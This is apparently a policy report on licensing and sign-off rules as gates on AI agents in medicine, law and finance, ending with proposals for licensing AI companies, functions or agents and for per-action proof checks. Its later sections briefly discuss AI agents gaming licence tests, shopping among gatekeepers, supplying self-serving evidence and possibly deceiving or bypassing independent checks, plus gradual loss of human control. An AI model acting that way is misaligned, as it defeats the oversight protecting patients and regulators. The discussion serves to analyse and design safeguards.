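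She doesn't call this corruption. The board members she watched had no connection to the doctor in that first hearing, but they could easily imagine themselves in his place. They also serve only a few days a year, and licence fees pay for their investigators, so more investigation means higher fees for their colleagues. She reports that 80 per cent of prison doctors in Louisiana have a history of serious discipline. Prison doctors aren't representative of doctors in general, since those with clean records can get better jobs, but the figure shows that doctors with serious disciplinary records can still work in prisons.

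Allensworth watched one state closely, and the cases that shocked her may not be typical. Her findings still matter for sign-off, which assumes that a professional who approves harmful work may lose the right to practise. If boards hesitate to suspend a doctor arrested for dealing opioids, they are unlikely to discipline one who approves AI prescriptions too quickly.

### Nominal supervision

Supervision is nominal when a professional lends a licence or signature to work they barely examine. The largest recent example in the United States involved house repossessions. In about half the states, a lender must go to court to take a house, and one of its employees must swear that the facts in the file are correct. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the mortgage company GMAC, testified that he signed up to 10,000 such documents a month without checking the details. At that rate, he had at most about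 a minute for each. Notaries falsely certified that he had signed in front of them.

Other lenders did the same, and the practice became known as robo-signing. Homeowners' lawyers exposed it in 2010 by questioning the people who had signed. In 2012 five large mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other abuses. The law had required two human checks, by the signer and the notary, and neither protected the homeowners.

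Medicine has a milder version. Where nurse practitioners need an agreement with a doctor, some doctors charge a monthly fee to sign it. Tennessee has long required the supervising doctor to review at least 20 per cent of a nurse practitioner's patient records. Suppose a doctor charges $1,000 a month to a nurse practitioner who sees 300 patients a month. Reviewing 60 records at five minutes each takes five hours, which is worth $600 at $120 an hour. The remaining $400 is rent, and if the doctor signs without reading the records, the full $1,000 is rent.

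AI makes nominal supervision more profitable because one person can sign off on far more work. A doctor can supervise only a limited number of nurse practitioners, but an AI agent can produce prescriptions as fast as the doctor can click to approve them. A doctor who was paid $2 per approval and spent ten seconds on each could earn $720 an hour. The company would have a named person to blame, but that person would not have looked at the patient's case.

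### What goes with real detection

The gatekeepers with a poor record had different weaknesses:

| Gatekeeper | Time per case | Independent information | Power to refuse | Who pays for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber who must check the opioid database | Minutes | Yes, from other doctors' prescriptions | Yes, before harm | The prescriber, through lawsuits or prosecution |
| Lawyer signing an AI-drafted filing | Up to the lawyer | Yes, if the lawyer looks | Yes, before filing | The lawyer, usually with a modest fine |
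| Cigna doctor signing denials | 1.2 seconds on average | In the patient's records, which nobody opened | Could approve the claim | Mostly the patient |
| Bank reporting suspicious payments | Varies | Yes, from account history | Yes, but the law rarely requires it | The bank, rarely but heavily |
| GMAC employee signing court papers | A minute at most | In the loan file, which he didn't check | Could decline to sign | Homeowners, and later the company |
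| Licensing board | Hours or days | From its own investigators and the courts | Can suspend or revoke a licence | Patients and clients |

Nobody can judge a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but giving reviewers more time isn't enough, since Tennessee's boards had months to act on the arrests. A legal minimum review time might prevent the worst cases, but a reviewer can still spend five minutes on the same file the AI saw and learn nothing new.

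Independent information seems to matter most. It separates the opioid databases from nearly every failure in the table and helps explain why the lung pathologists did well. The check doesn't always need a human. Software could look up a case citation or a patient's prescriptions every time. Humans are more valuable where the information can only be observed in person, as when a notary sees that a signer is frightened.

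The power to refuse is valuable only if the gatekeeper gains nothing by misusing it. Cigna's doctors refused too much because the insurer saved money, and banks may refuse too little because a launderer is a paying customer. The effect of personal liability is less clear. Prescribers and lawyers both face it, but many lawyers still filed invented cases. A penalty probably works best when someone else is likely to find the mistake. The airline in *Mata* stood to benefit if its lawyers exposed the fake cases, and homeowners stood to benefit when their lawyers exposed robo-signing. When nobody reads a patient's prescription, there is no opposing side looking for errors in it.

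Review failed for different reasons in the trials and in the records. Doctors in the trials mostly looked at the cases but were misled. In the Pakistani trial, they had 75 minutes for six patients, or more than 12 minutes each. Cigna's doctors and GMAC's signer hardly looked at all. Better explanations might help the first group but would not help the second, so the trials probably overstate how well a busy gatekeeper would do.

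In other ways, the trials may understate how well gatekeepers catch errors. No patient could die and nobody could sue, so the doctors had less reason to be careful than they would at work. The trials also counted all errors, while a real gatekeeper can concentrate on the few that would do serious damage.

Extra information helped prescribers but misled some of the dermatologists, probably because of where it came from. Pharmacies supply the records in the opioid database, and patients can't edit them, whereas the AI chose the citations that appeared to support its own answer. When an agent supplies the evidence for its own request, the reviewer is in the same position as the dermatologists.

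Trials also provide very little evidence about abuse. They test whether gatekeepers catch honest mistakes in fixed cases, while a fraudster who fails with one story can try a better one. The evidence on abuse comes almost entirely from records like those of the banks and the opioid databases, and most of it predates AI agents that can approach thousands of gatekeepers at once.

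## Usage figures and growth models: how much the gates slow AI

Licensing laws have not kept AI out of the licensed professions, and most American doctors now use it at work. The laws mainly stop an AI agent from finishing a job without a human. Waiting for that human can slow the whole job, even if the law reserves only a small part of it for licence holders. Nobody seems to have measured the total delay, so any estimate has to start with the number of people who hold a licence.

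### How much work needs a licence

In 2025, 21.6 per cent of employed Americans held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share varies greatly between occupations:

| Occupation group | Employed (millions) | Share with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical staff | 10.4 | 71.3% |
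| Legal | 1.9 | 59.8% |
| Education and libraries | 9.5 | 48.3% |
| Business and financial operations | 10.2 | 17.3% |
| Sales, including real estate | 14.2 | 14.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 16.4 | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.7 | 6.4% |

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that 5 per cent of American workers needed a licence in 1960 and 25 per cent in 2020.

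The share of tasks that an AI agent is barred from doing is much smaller than a fifth, because licensed people spend much of their time on work that needs no licence. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2017 survey in which lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day. They spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administrative work and collecting payments. The share of work that needs a licence is probably higher in medicine, since doctors in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reported a median of 35 hours a week of direct patient care.

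The count also includes hairdressers and electricians, whose work an AI agent couldn't do even if the law allowed it. The groups that contain doctors, nurses, lawyers, financial advisers and estate agents have about 12.4 million licence holders, or 7.6 per cent of all workers. But the count leaves out unlicensed people whose work depends on a bank's identity check or a closed database.

### The bottleneck formula

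Suppose a share g of a process can't be sped up, and AI does the rest k times faster. If the process used to take one day, the reserved part still takes g days and the rest takes (1 − g)/k days. The whole process therefore runs faster by a factor of

1 / (g + (1 − g)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

Suppose only a licensed person may do four hours of a ten-hour job, so g is 40 per cent. If AI does the other six hours' work 20 times faster, that work takes 18 minutes and the whole job takes 4.3 hours, making it about 2.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast software would leave the four reserved hours, so the gain can never exceed 2.5 times.

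| Reserved share of the process | Rest runs 5 times faster | Rest runs 20 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 times | 10.3 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 4.2 times | 5 times |
| 40% | 1.9 times | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |

Once the software is fast, changing the law helps more than improving the software. In the ten-hour job, making the software 1,000 times faster instead of 20 times would raise the gain only from 2.3 to 2.5 times. Halving the reserved share, with the software still 20 times faster, would raise it to 4.2 times.

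The reserved share includes waiting time. If a signing takes ten minutes but the notary has no free appointment for two days, the gate delays the work by two days. A company can shorten the queue by paying more reviewers, or shorten each review by having reviewers check less carefully, but they will then miss more mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks which are hard to improve may limit growth, however good machines get at everything else. Suppose people want goods and services in fixed proportions, and AI makes every worker except the 12.4 million licence holders 20 times more productive. Output would rise about eightfold instead of twentyfold, and 62 per cent of workers would end up in the licensed jobs.

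That calculation exaggerates the effect of the gates, because much other work, such as building houses, will also be slow to automate. If half of all work were hard to automate for reasons unrelated to licensing, AI would raise output 1.9 times without the gates and 1.7 times with them. The difference would be smaller still if customers switched to substitutes that need no licence. So the gates may have only a modest effect on growth until AI can do most physical work, even if they greatly slow particular services.

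### Who uses AI, and for what

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81 per cent of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023. The underlying survey of 1,692 doctors in early 2026 defines the 81 per cent as "any awareness or use". That figure includes 9 per cent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72 per cent reported using at least one.

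Most of this use falls well short of independent medical practice. In the survey, 39 per cent of doctors used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30 per cent to draft documents such as discharge instructions and progress notes, and 17 per cent to help with diagnosis, up from 12 per cent in 2024.

Comparisons with unlicensed occupations are rough because surveys ask different questions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters who expect very fast AI progress, cites a survey in which 62 per cent of programmers used AI to help them code. It also cites a 2024 study in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The figures are old, but there is no sign in them that licensed lawyers were slower to try AI than unlicensed programmers.

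The difference is clearer for AI agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimates how far each occupation has adopted them, using agent configurations on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Oral surgeons and podiatrists score low, while management analysts and technical writers score high. Tyre builders also score low because their work is manual, so licensing can't explain the whole pattern. The GitHub data probably miss agents that hospitals and law firms run privately.

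*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, notes that adoption varies widely even among occupations that look equally suited to AI, which suggests that workers and workplaces matter too. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compared nine occupations and found that AI could do more than people were using it for, and that people worked with AI more often than they let it work alone.

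According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study of Claude use lists legal restrictions and the need for human review among the reasons that use lags behind what is possible. Anthropic's example is authorising medication refills and sending the prescriptions to pharmacies. Utah's Doctronic pilot has a waiver for this task, but its AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so removing the legal barrier doesn't guarantee rapid use.

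### How AI spreads under a licence

A doctor or lawyer can start using AI without a licensing board's permission, because they remain responsible for the result. AI can therefore do a growing share of the preparatory work while the law still bars it from working alone. The American Medical Association favours this arrangement, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*.

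Customers can also do the preparation themselves. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, described a friend who had a chatbot prepare a legal document and then paid a lawyer only to review it, for a fraction of the price of a full consultation. Suppose a full consultation takes five hours and a review takes one, both at $260 an hour, the average rate in the 2017 lawyers' survey. The price drops from $1,300 to $260, but it can't drop much further while a lawyer has to spend an hour on each document.

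Liability, as well as licensing, keeps professionals cautious about AI. When the American Medical Association asked doctors which regulatory action would most increase their trust in AI, 31 per cent put clear rules on liability first, more than chose any other action. A hospital that expects to lose a lawsuit over an AI system's mistake may keep a doctor in charge even if the state would let the system work alone.

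### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

The best-known case for expecting slow change is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not produce an equally sudden change in hospitals or courts. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

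The essay points to about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques, and the essay gives safety as a major reason. More complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

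Curl and colleagues expect other limits to remain in law even if the licensing rules change. Each side in a lawsuit wants to outdo the other, so both may use AI to produce more work. When documents became digital, lawyers could search them faster, but they also demanded and handed over far more of them. One trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties exchange over 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Judges also have to read what the AI agents write. Abolishing the lawyer's licence might therefore make wills much cheaper without doing the same for lawsuits.

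Narayanan and Kapoor don't defend every gate that supports their forecast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that slowing change can gain time, but they give bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. Curl and colleagues report that over 70 per cent of people sued for debt lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. A rule that slows AI in this field has a downside for those people.

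### How people get around the gates

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend months choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can consult a chatbot immediately, and patients can consult one without seeing a doctor. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30 per cent of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI for health questions, while 8 per cent said that most patients told them they were.

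Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that access to a tool doesn't show how much people use it or what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. They also argued that the figures for doctors mostly reflect low-risk tasks. The 2026 survey partly supports both sides, since total use by doctors has grown very fast but use for diagnosis has grown by only five percentage points in about two years.

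The reply about customers is strongest when the customer needs only advice. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that an eviction notice is invalid can act on that without a lawyer, but a patient who wants a prescription drug still needs a clinician to prescribe it.

Firms can also move work to settings where the law doesn't require a licence. Owners may sell their own property, so a company with 500 houses could have its staff sell them with an AI agent instead of paying a broker. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a more general incentive to replace people with AI. Employers must meet minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Licensing reverses that advantage for acts reserved for licence holders, but it may encourage companies to redesign services to include fewer of those acts.

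Legislatures can remove a gate altogether, as Texas did for legal software in 1999. But licensing has grown since 1960, and several states have recently added limits on AI, so legislatures may not remove gates just because the software works well. Still, the formula suggests that pressure on them to do so will increase, because the reserved step accounts for more of the remaining delay as the other steps get faster.

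### Whether the delay makes AI safer

Slower adoption gives regulators time to find an AI agent's faults before millions of people rely on it. This helps most with harms that licensed services can cause, such as wrong prescriptions. It does much less to reduce the risk that AI systems become too capable for people to control, because the gates don't apply to the work that makes AI more capable.

US law generally requires no licence to write software or train an AI model. The AI Futures Project expects the most important users of AI to be the AI companies themselves, the government and the military, and notes that the companies face little regulation. If AI systems speed up AI research, they could become much more capable while still being legally barred from selling a house. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise says that his framework holds unless a discontinuity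 occurs, such as through self-improving AI. However, he doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The gates could slow AI research by reducing what AI companies earn from medicine and law. This effect is probably small, since the companies can sell to programmers and other workers who don't need a licence. Delaying AI's entry into licensed work could also make later changes more abrupt. If AI models improve for ten years while the law keeps them from treating patients, a legislature that then lets them do so will have little experience of how they fail.

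These gates also work only on people who obey the law or have something to lose. A hospital will wait for permission before it lets an AI agent prescribe, but a foreign fraudster will not, and may be able to use the same model. A rule that slows only careful operators reduces the benefit to the public while preventing little deliberate misuse. Checks that criminals can't avoid, such as a bank's check before it releases money, are more useful against this misuse than a licence requirement they can ignore.

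### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to keep humans involved regardless of how many errors those humans catch. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and a government that relies on human soldiers and officials has to consider that they may refuse orders. If AI did this work, the government would lose those reasons, even if elections continued. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can give taxpayers less attention.

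Humans could lose influence in this way without any AI system trying to seize power. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that didn't, and the winners could spend their profits lobbying for more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and possibly extinction.

This argument supports some rules that reserve work for humans. If every firm must employ a human decision-maker, no firm can undercut the others by doing without one. Letting a doctor or notary refuse requests also leaves humans some power, but that power means little if they approve whatever the software proposes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem in government, where politicians might formally make decisions while relying on AI to advise them and write the laws.

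Licensing also protects only a minority of workers. If a government still needed its doctors and lawyers but could do without most other workers, it would have little economic reason to listen to the majority. The licensed minority might use its position mainly for itself, as North Carolina's dentists did.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the paper describes only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people who see AI taking over would form opinions about it, organise and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. The state bans on AI therapy are a small example of such a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

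Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection about resistance and reply that companies that profit from automation will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The recent victories of doctors' associations favour Jedlička so far, but those associations still represent people whose work hospitals and patients need. Their success is therefore weak evidence that people could resist once AI had replaced them.

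Norway also complicates the comparison with oil states, because it has large oil revenues and a responsive democratic government. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens' work, but no country has yet tested what happens when it hardly depends on that work at all.

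## Proposals to license AI systems or to check their actions

In the United States, an AI agent can do reserved work mainly when a licensed human signs off on it or a state grants the developer a temporary waiver. Several proposals would create more lasting arrangements. A state could license the company that runs the AI, authorise an AI system for one task, or license agents field by field. It could also check each important action, whether a person or an AI proposes it.

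| Design | What gets permission | Who is liable | What evidence earns it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company licence | A company that treats patients through AI | The company | Results at least as good as a careful human's | A state official |
| Authorisation for one function | An AI system doing a defined task | Developer, clinic and doctor, each for what they control | Evidence for that task, then continued good performance | Presumably whoever granted it |
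| Agent licence | An AI agent in one field | An owner with insurance | Tests in that field | The field's regulator |
| Engineer licence | A person who builds AI products | The engineer and the employer | Training and an exam | The profession's own board |
| Check on each action | One action | The agent's operator, and any source that supplied a false record | Proof of the relevant facts | The state, by changing which proofs it requires |

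There is already a complete draft law for the company licence. The entries on liability and withdrawal show how the agent licences, the engineer licences and the check on each action would most likely work.

### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written the AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac, reports that version 2.1 came out on 25 September 2026. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa had introduced earlier versions that year, but neither state passed one.

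*The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) is a bill that would let a state license a company to treat patients through AI. Its August text, version 2.0, bases the requirements on how independently the software works and how dangerous the patient's condition is. Software that suggests treatments to someone with a stable chronic illness needs no licence, but software that diagnoses or prescribes without a human always needs one. A licensed company's AI could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

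A new company would normally start with a two-year provisional licence. During that time, the state could limit how many patients it treats or require doctors to confirm a set number of decisions. The company would get a full licence if its results matched or beat those of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". This is a better test than most human professionals face, because it measures actual work and not just exam answers.

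The company could exceed the limit on patient numbers, however, to treat people who live in an area short of health workers, have several chronic conditions or can't get a timely appointment, as long as the patient consents and a doctor provides a referral or attestation. In a rural state, these people could be a large share of all patients. The exception doesn't remove any requirement for doctors to review the AI's decisions.

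The state would have 30 days to say whether an application is complete and another 90 to decide on it, or 120 if the research needs an ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence after swearing that it met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. In the August text, that licence lasts at most 90 days, but the AI could treat thousands of patients in that time based only on the company's sworn statement. A safer default would let the company start only if a doctor approved every decision.

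### How an AI company could capture the regulator

Under the bill, a state official called the division director would license and discipline companies, with advice from a board of nine members whom the governor appoints and can dismiss. Four would be licensed health professionals, four would be experts in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety, and one would represent the public. A new rule that materially restricts licensed AI companies, or makes it materially harder to enter the market, would need six of the board's nine votes. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

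Any four members could therefore block a new restriction. If the four experts had close ties to AI companies, they could do so even when all the health professionals and the public member disagreed. Loosening a rule would need no such vote. The August text limits members to two terms to discourage capture, but it doesn't bar them from working for an AI company or owning shares in one. Banning such interests would improve the text, as would letting urgent safety rules pass by a simple majority.

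If one company harms patients, the director could suspend or revoke its licence without the two-thirds board vote needed for a general rule, and the company could then go to court. Acting would be harder if several companies built their services on the same faulty AI model, because the director would have to act against each of them separately or find six votes for a general rule.

No other licensing board could restrict the use of a licensed AI company's services. That would stop a medical board from restricting these services to protect its members' income. Putting a state official in charge would avoid the antitrust problem that North Carolina's dentists faced. But excluding other boards would remove a second regulator who might notice a danger the director had missed.

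The most lenient state's standards could also end up applying in other states. The bill would require a state to license a company that another state has fully authorised for a similar service, unless the other state's rules are materially less protective or the company is in trouble there. A company would apply first wherever full authorisation was easiest to get.

### What an injured patient could recover

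The company would owe patients a duty of care and could be sued for malpractice. The doctor it names as medical director would not automatically be liable for what the AI does. Patients would have one clear defendant, an advantage over a waiver that leaves courts to work out who is responsible.

The company might not have enough money to pay injured patients. The August text requires insurance that takes account of the number of patients, but its example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, which is typical for a single American doctor. Suppose a faulty update injures 200 patients and each has $100,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The company would owe them $20 million, but $3 million would cover only 30 of them. The company would also post a bond of at least $50,000, and that minimum would cover half of one claim. Insurance that rises with the number of patients, with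 no fixed total, would suit an AI service much better.

During the provisional period, the bill would also cap damages for pain and other non-financial harm, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Each state would set the amount. Suppose the cap is $250,000, a retired patient has $40,000 in medical bills, and a jury values the patient's suffering at $900,000. The patient would get $290,000 instead of $940,000. Many states already cap such damages for human doctors, so this isn't always special treatment for AI, but the cap would apply while the company has the least evidence that its service is safe.

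Patients may also struggle to prove what went wrong. Companies would have to keep a copy of each version of their system for two years so that an auditor could replay its decisions. But the requirement leaves out parts the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, which may have made the decision in a service built on it.

A state licence can't override federal law. The bill treats the AI services it covers as medical practice and offers a licence that doesn't require clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA could still decide that the software is a medical device, and a pharmacy might doubt that a company is a practitioner "licensed by law" to prescribe.

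### Authorising an AI system for one function

The American Medical Association (AMA) moved towards a different design during 2026. In March, one of its members, Tyroch (2026), proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* that it oppose licences for AI altogether. Tyroch asked the AMA to draft one law against using AI as a substitute for a doctor in prescribing or managing care, and another to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI "providers" to get independent licences. The second law would not have stopped a legislature from creating such a licence, because the Federation represents the boards but doesn't issue licences.

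In June the AMA's delegates adopted a milder policy, which Pierce traces to a proposal from the Texas delegation. The delegates called for AI tools to work under the treating doctor's direction and to have auditable evidence of safety. They also asked for a study of how to regulate and license autonomous AI, including its "potential impact on the profession", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). With that phrase, they acknowledged fairly openly that doctors' own interests were part of the question.

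Under the AMA's October framework, an AI agent may perform a clinical function only if evidence supports it and its performance stays high (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The framework's four questions cover what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. A footnote quoted in Nonalgorithmic defines the framework's term "licensure" as permission for an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine. In November, the AMA announced a further policy in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, and the answer in the headline was "Not AI". The two positions are compatible, since a system can have permission to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs without being a doctor.

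The AMA's liability brief, also from October, divides responsibility according to who had the authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. If an AI system renews a blood thinner at a dangerous dose, the developer is responsible if the software misread the patient's test result. The clinic is responsible if it used the software on patients too frail for the approved function. A doctor is responsible only for judgement that he or she had a real chance to exercise, so a doctor who was named on the prescription but never saw the case might owe nothing.

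This gives each party a reason to fix the problems it controls, but it is harder on the patient, who may have to sue all three while each blames the others. A state could combine the two approaches by letting the patient recover everything from the company that provided the service, and letting that company then claim a share from the developer or the clinic.

The two designs are less different than they seem. Nonalgorithmic objects that the Cicero bill licenses AI as a provider while the AMA would license a function, but the bill also limits each company to the uses it declared and to what its AI has shown it can do. The more important differences are who has to prove their case and who chooses the decision-makers. The bill presumes that AI services are lawful unless someone identifies a specific risk, whereas the AMA's framework gives an AI system no clinical authority until it has earned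 it.

The AMA's approach would need a body to grant and withdraw permission. One candidate is an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that a team led by Bergman has asked Congress to create this office. A national office would spare developers 50 separate applications, but regulatory capture would affect every state at once.

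### Safety reasons and financial interests

Doctors have good safety reasons to want a human involved. A patient with chest pain may leave out something that a doctor would notice in person. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, gave this example in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* and doubted that anyone would want an AI model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency room. This safety argument is much weaker for a repeat prescription that a doctor would have approved from the same file without seeing the patient.

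Axios also describes an opinion piece in *JAMA*, a medical journal the AMA publishes, whose authors include the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks better than doctors, without supervision, by 2030, and warn that keeping humans in the loop may make results worse. The trials in which AI alone outperformed doctors using it support their view on accuracy, but don't show how AI would do with patients who lie, panic or can't describe their symptoms.

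The AMA has a financial interest as well. Under its existing policy, reproduced in Tyroch's resolution, a "qualified human" should generally be able to override AI in medical decisions, and that human must be a licensed physician. A nurse practitioner who may legally prescribe alone would not qualify. If safety were the only concern, the definition would depend on whether someone can catch the AI's mistakes. The same policy lists specialty societies among those "best positioned" to set standards for AI in their fields, although their members would lose work to it.

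The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says that the aim is not to preserve every task doctors do today, but it gives doctors a central role in deciding which tasks to give up. Few professions would often use such a role in ways that reduced their own income.

AI companies' interests are just as plain in the Cicero bill. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), a memo on an earlier version, promised a path to reimbursement, legal certainty for investors and a way for startups to avoid waiting years for federal clearance. The bill would forbid insurers to refuse payment for a necessary service just because AI provided it. Patients could gain from this too, because many can't afford care their insurance doesn't cover. The institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, which summarizes the case for the bill, also points to months-long waits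 for specialists and to consumer apps that already give medical advice without insurance or oversight. Both are real harms that a ban on licensed AI would do little to reduce.

The bill also addresses some conflicts of interest. It would ban advertising during treatment and let the state investigate when an AI system sends unusually many patients to the company's own pharmacy or specialists. Few human professionals face such a statistical audit.

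Under either design, the standard of evidence is the easiest part to manipulate. Suppose ordinary doctors handle 80 per cent of a set of cases correctly and an AI system handles 85 per cent. A board of doctors could demand 95 per cent and justify it as caution, while a board of AI experts could choose cases that suit the software. The best safeguard is to have people with no stake in either side choose the cases, test doctors and AI on the same ones, count dangerous errors separately, and publish the results. The state should then have to give a reason for holding AI to a higher standard than doctors, such as the risk that one fault will injure many patients at once.

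### Licences for agents and for the engineers who build them

In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of how agents may change markets, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh suggest that agents could need licences to work in particular fields, not only medicine. An agent that helps someone buy a house might need one licence to negotiate the price and another to arrange the mortgage, as people who do these jobs do now.

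The main practical problem is deciding what counts as the same agent. A human lawyer is the same person after a training course, but an AI agent may behave quite differently after its developer changes the underlying model, its instructions or the software it can use. If each version needs its own licence and testing takes six weeks, a developer that updates its agent every month will replace each version before it is licensed. If the licence also covers future versions, the original test soon proves little about the agent in use. A regulator could run an automatic test on every update and require a full review only when the results change noticeably. It would have to keep some test cases secret and replace them often, or developers could train their agents to pass the test.

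An agent has no money of its own, so the licence would need to name an owner who carries insurance. Withdrawing a licence would have a larger effect than it does for humans, because suspending a widely used agent could stop a million tasks the same day, while suspending a lawyer stops only one person's work. Regulators may hesitate to suspend such an agent, especially if its customers have no alternative. They would have a more limited option if the licence let them suspend a single function, such as sending offers, and leave the agent free to do research.

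Large developers could capture this system by supporting expensive tests. A $2 million licence costs 20 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $200 per customer for a company with 10,000. The established company could sincerely call for strict safety rules and still expect them to drive out its competitors. A state could guard against this by paying for the tests itself and recovering the cost through a small charge on each use of a licensed agent.

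In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues for licensing AI engineers rather than AI systems. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial products, and their profession would develop technical standards for each field and police its own members. Licensed engineers would have a duty to the public as well as to their employers, which would put them in a stronger position to refuse to release an unsafe system. A narrow version of this already applies at brokerage firms, where the people mainly responsible for designing share-trading algorithms must pass an exam.

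The proposal puts the duty on the people who can prevent a fault, long before a customer uses the agent. But hundreds of people may work on one AI model, and a dangerous behaviour may not follow from any one engineer's decision. Self-policing is also a serious weakness, because Allensworth saw that Tennessee's boards were slow to act against their own members. Engineers could also use the licence to keep newcomers out and raise their own pay. A board with a majority of outsiders and a duty to investigate every serious accident would be less likely to be lenient with engineers or to restrict entry for their benefit.

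### Checking each action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes to let an agent take a consequential action only with proof from an authoritative source. The check therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent is honest or competent. Suppose an agent wants to renew a prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner whose safe dose depends partly on how well the patient's kidneys work. A system of this kind could handle the request as follows:

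1. The agent reads the patient's message and drafts a 30-day renewal. Nobody checks this step, because a draft can't hurt anyone.
2. The agent submits the order. Separate software that the agent can't alter recognises a prescription as consequential and looks up which facts need proof.
3. The pharmacy network confirms the existing prescription and lists the patient's other drugs. A laboratory supplies a recent kidney test, and the state licensing board confirms that the responsible prescriber still has a licence. Each source signs its statement digitally, so any later change will show.
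4. The checking software verifies the signatures and makes sure that every statement is recent and concerns this patient. It then compares the dose with the kidney result and looks for dangerous combinations of drugs.
5. If everything matches, the software gives the pharmacy a permission that works once, for this patient, drug and dose. If a proof is missing, the request goes to a human.

This addresses the objection that an agent can keep asking gatekeepers until one says yes. An agent that approaches 100 notaries may find a careless one, but it gets the same kidney result however many times it asks. This also prevents an agent from choosing the evidence for its own request, as the AI did when its citations misled the dermatologists.

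Parts of the design have been tried, in laws that required prescribers to check an opioid database and in automatic limits on securities orders. Utah's Doctronic pilot comes closest to the design because its software compares each request with pharmacy records, but the company's own system makes that comparison. None of these examples tests whether an agent could deceive or bypass an independent check, and no state appears to have required signed proofs for AI prescriptions.

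Even a perfect check would catch only dangers that appear in somebody's records. If the patient began bleeding yesterday and has told no one, every proof will be genuine but the renewal will still be dangerous. If 60 of every 100 harmful renewals conflict with a record and the other 40 depend on something only the patient knows, the system can stop at most 60. It will also delay patients who have no recent test, many of whom would be safe. For some decisions, such as whether to settle a lawsuit, there may be no authoritative source to consult.

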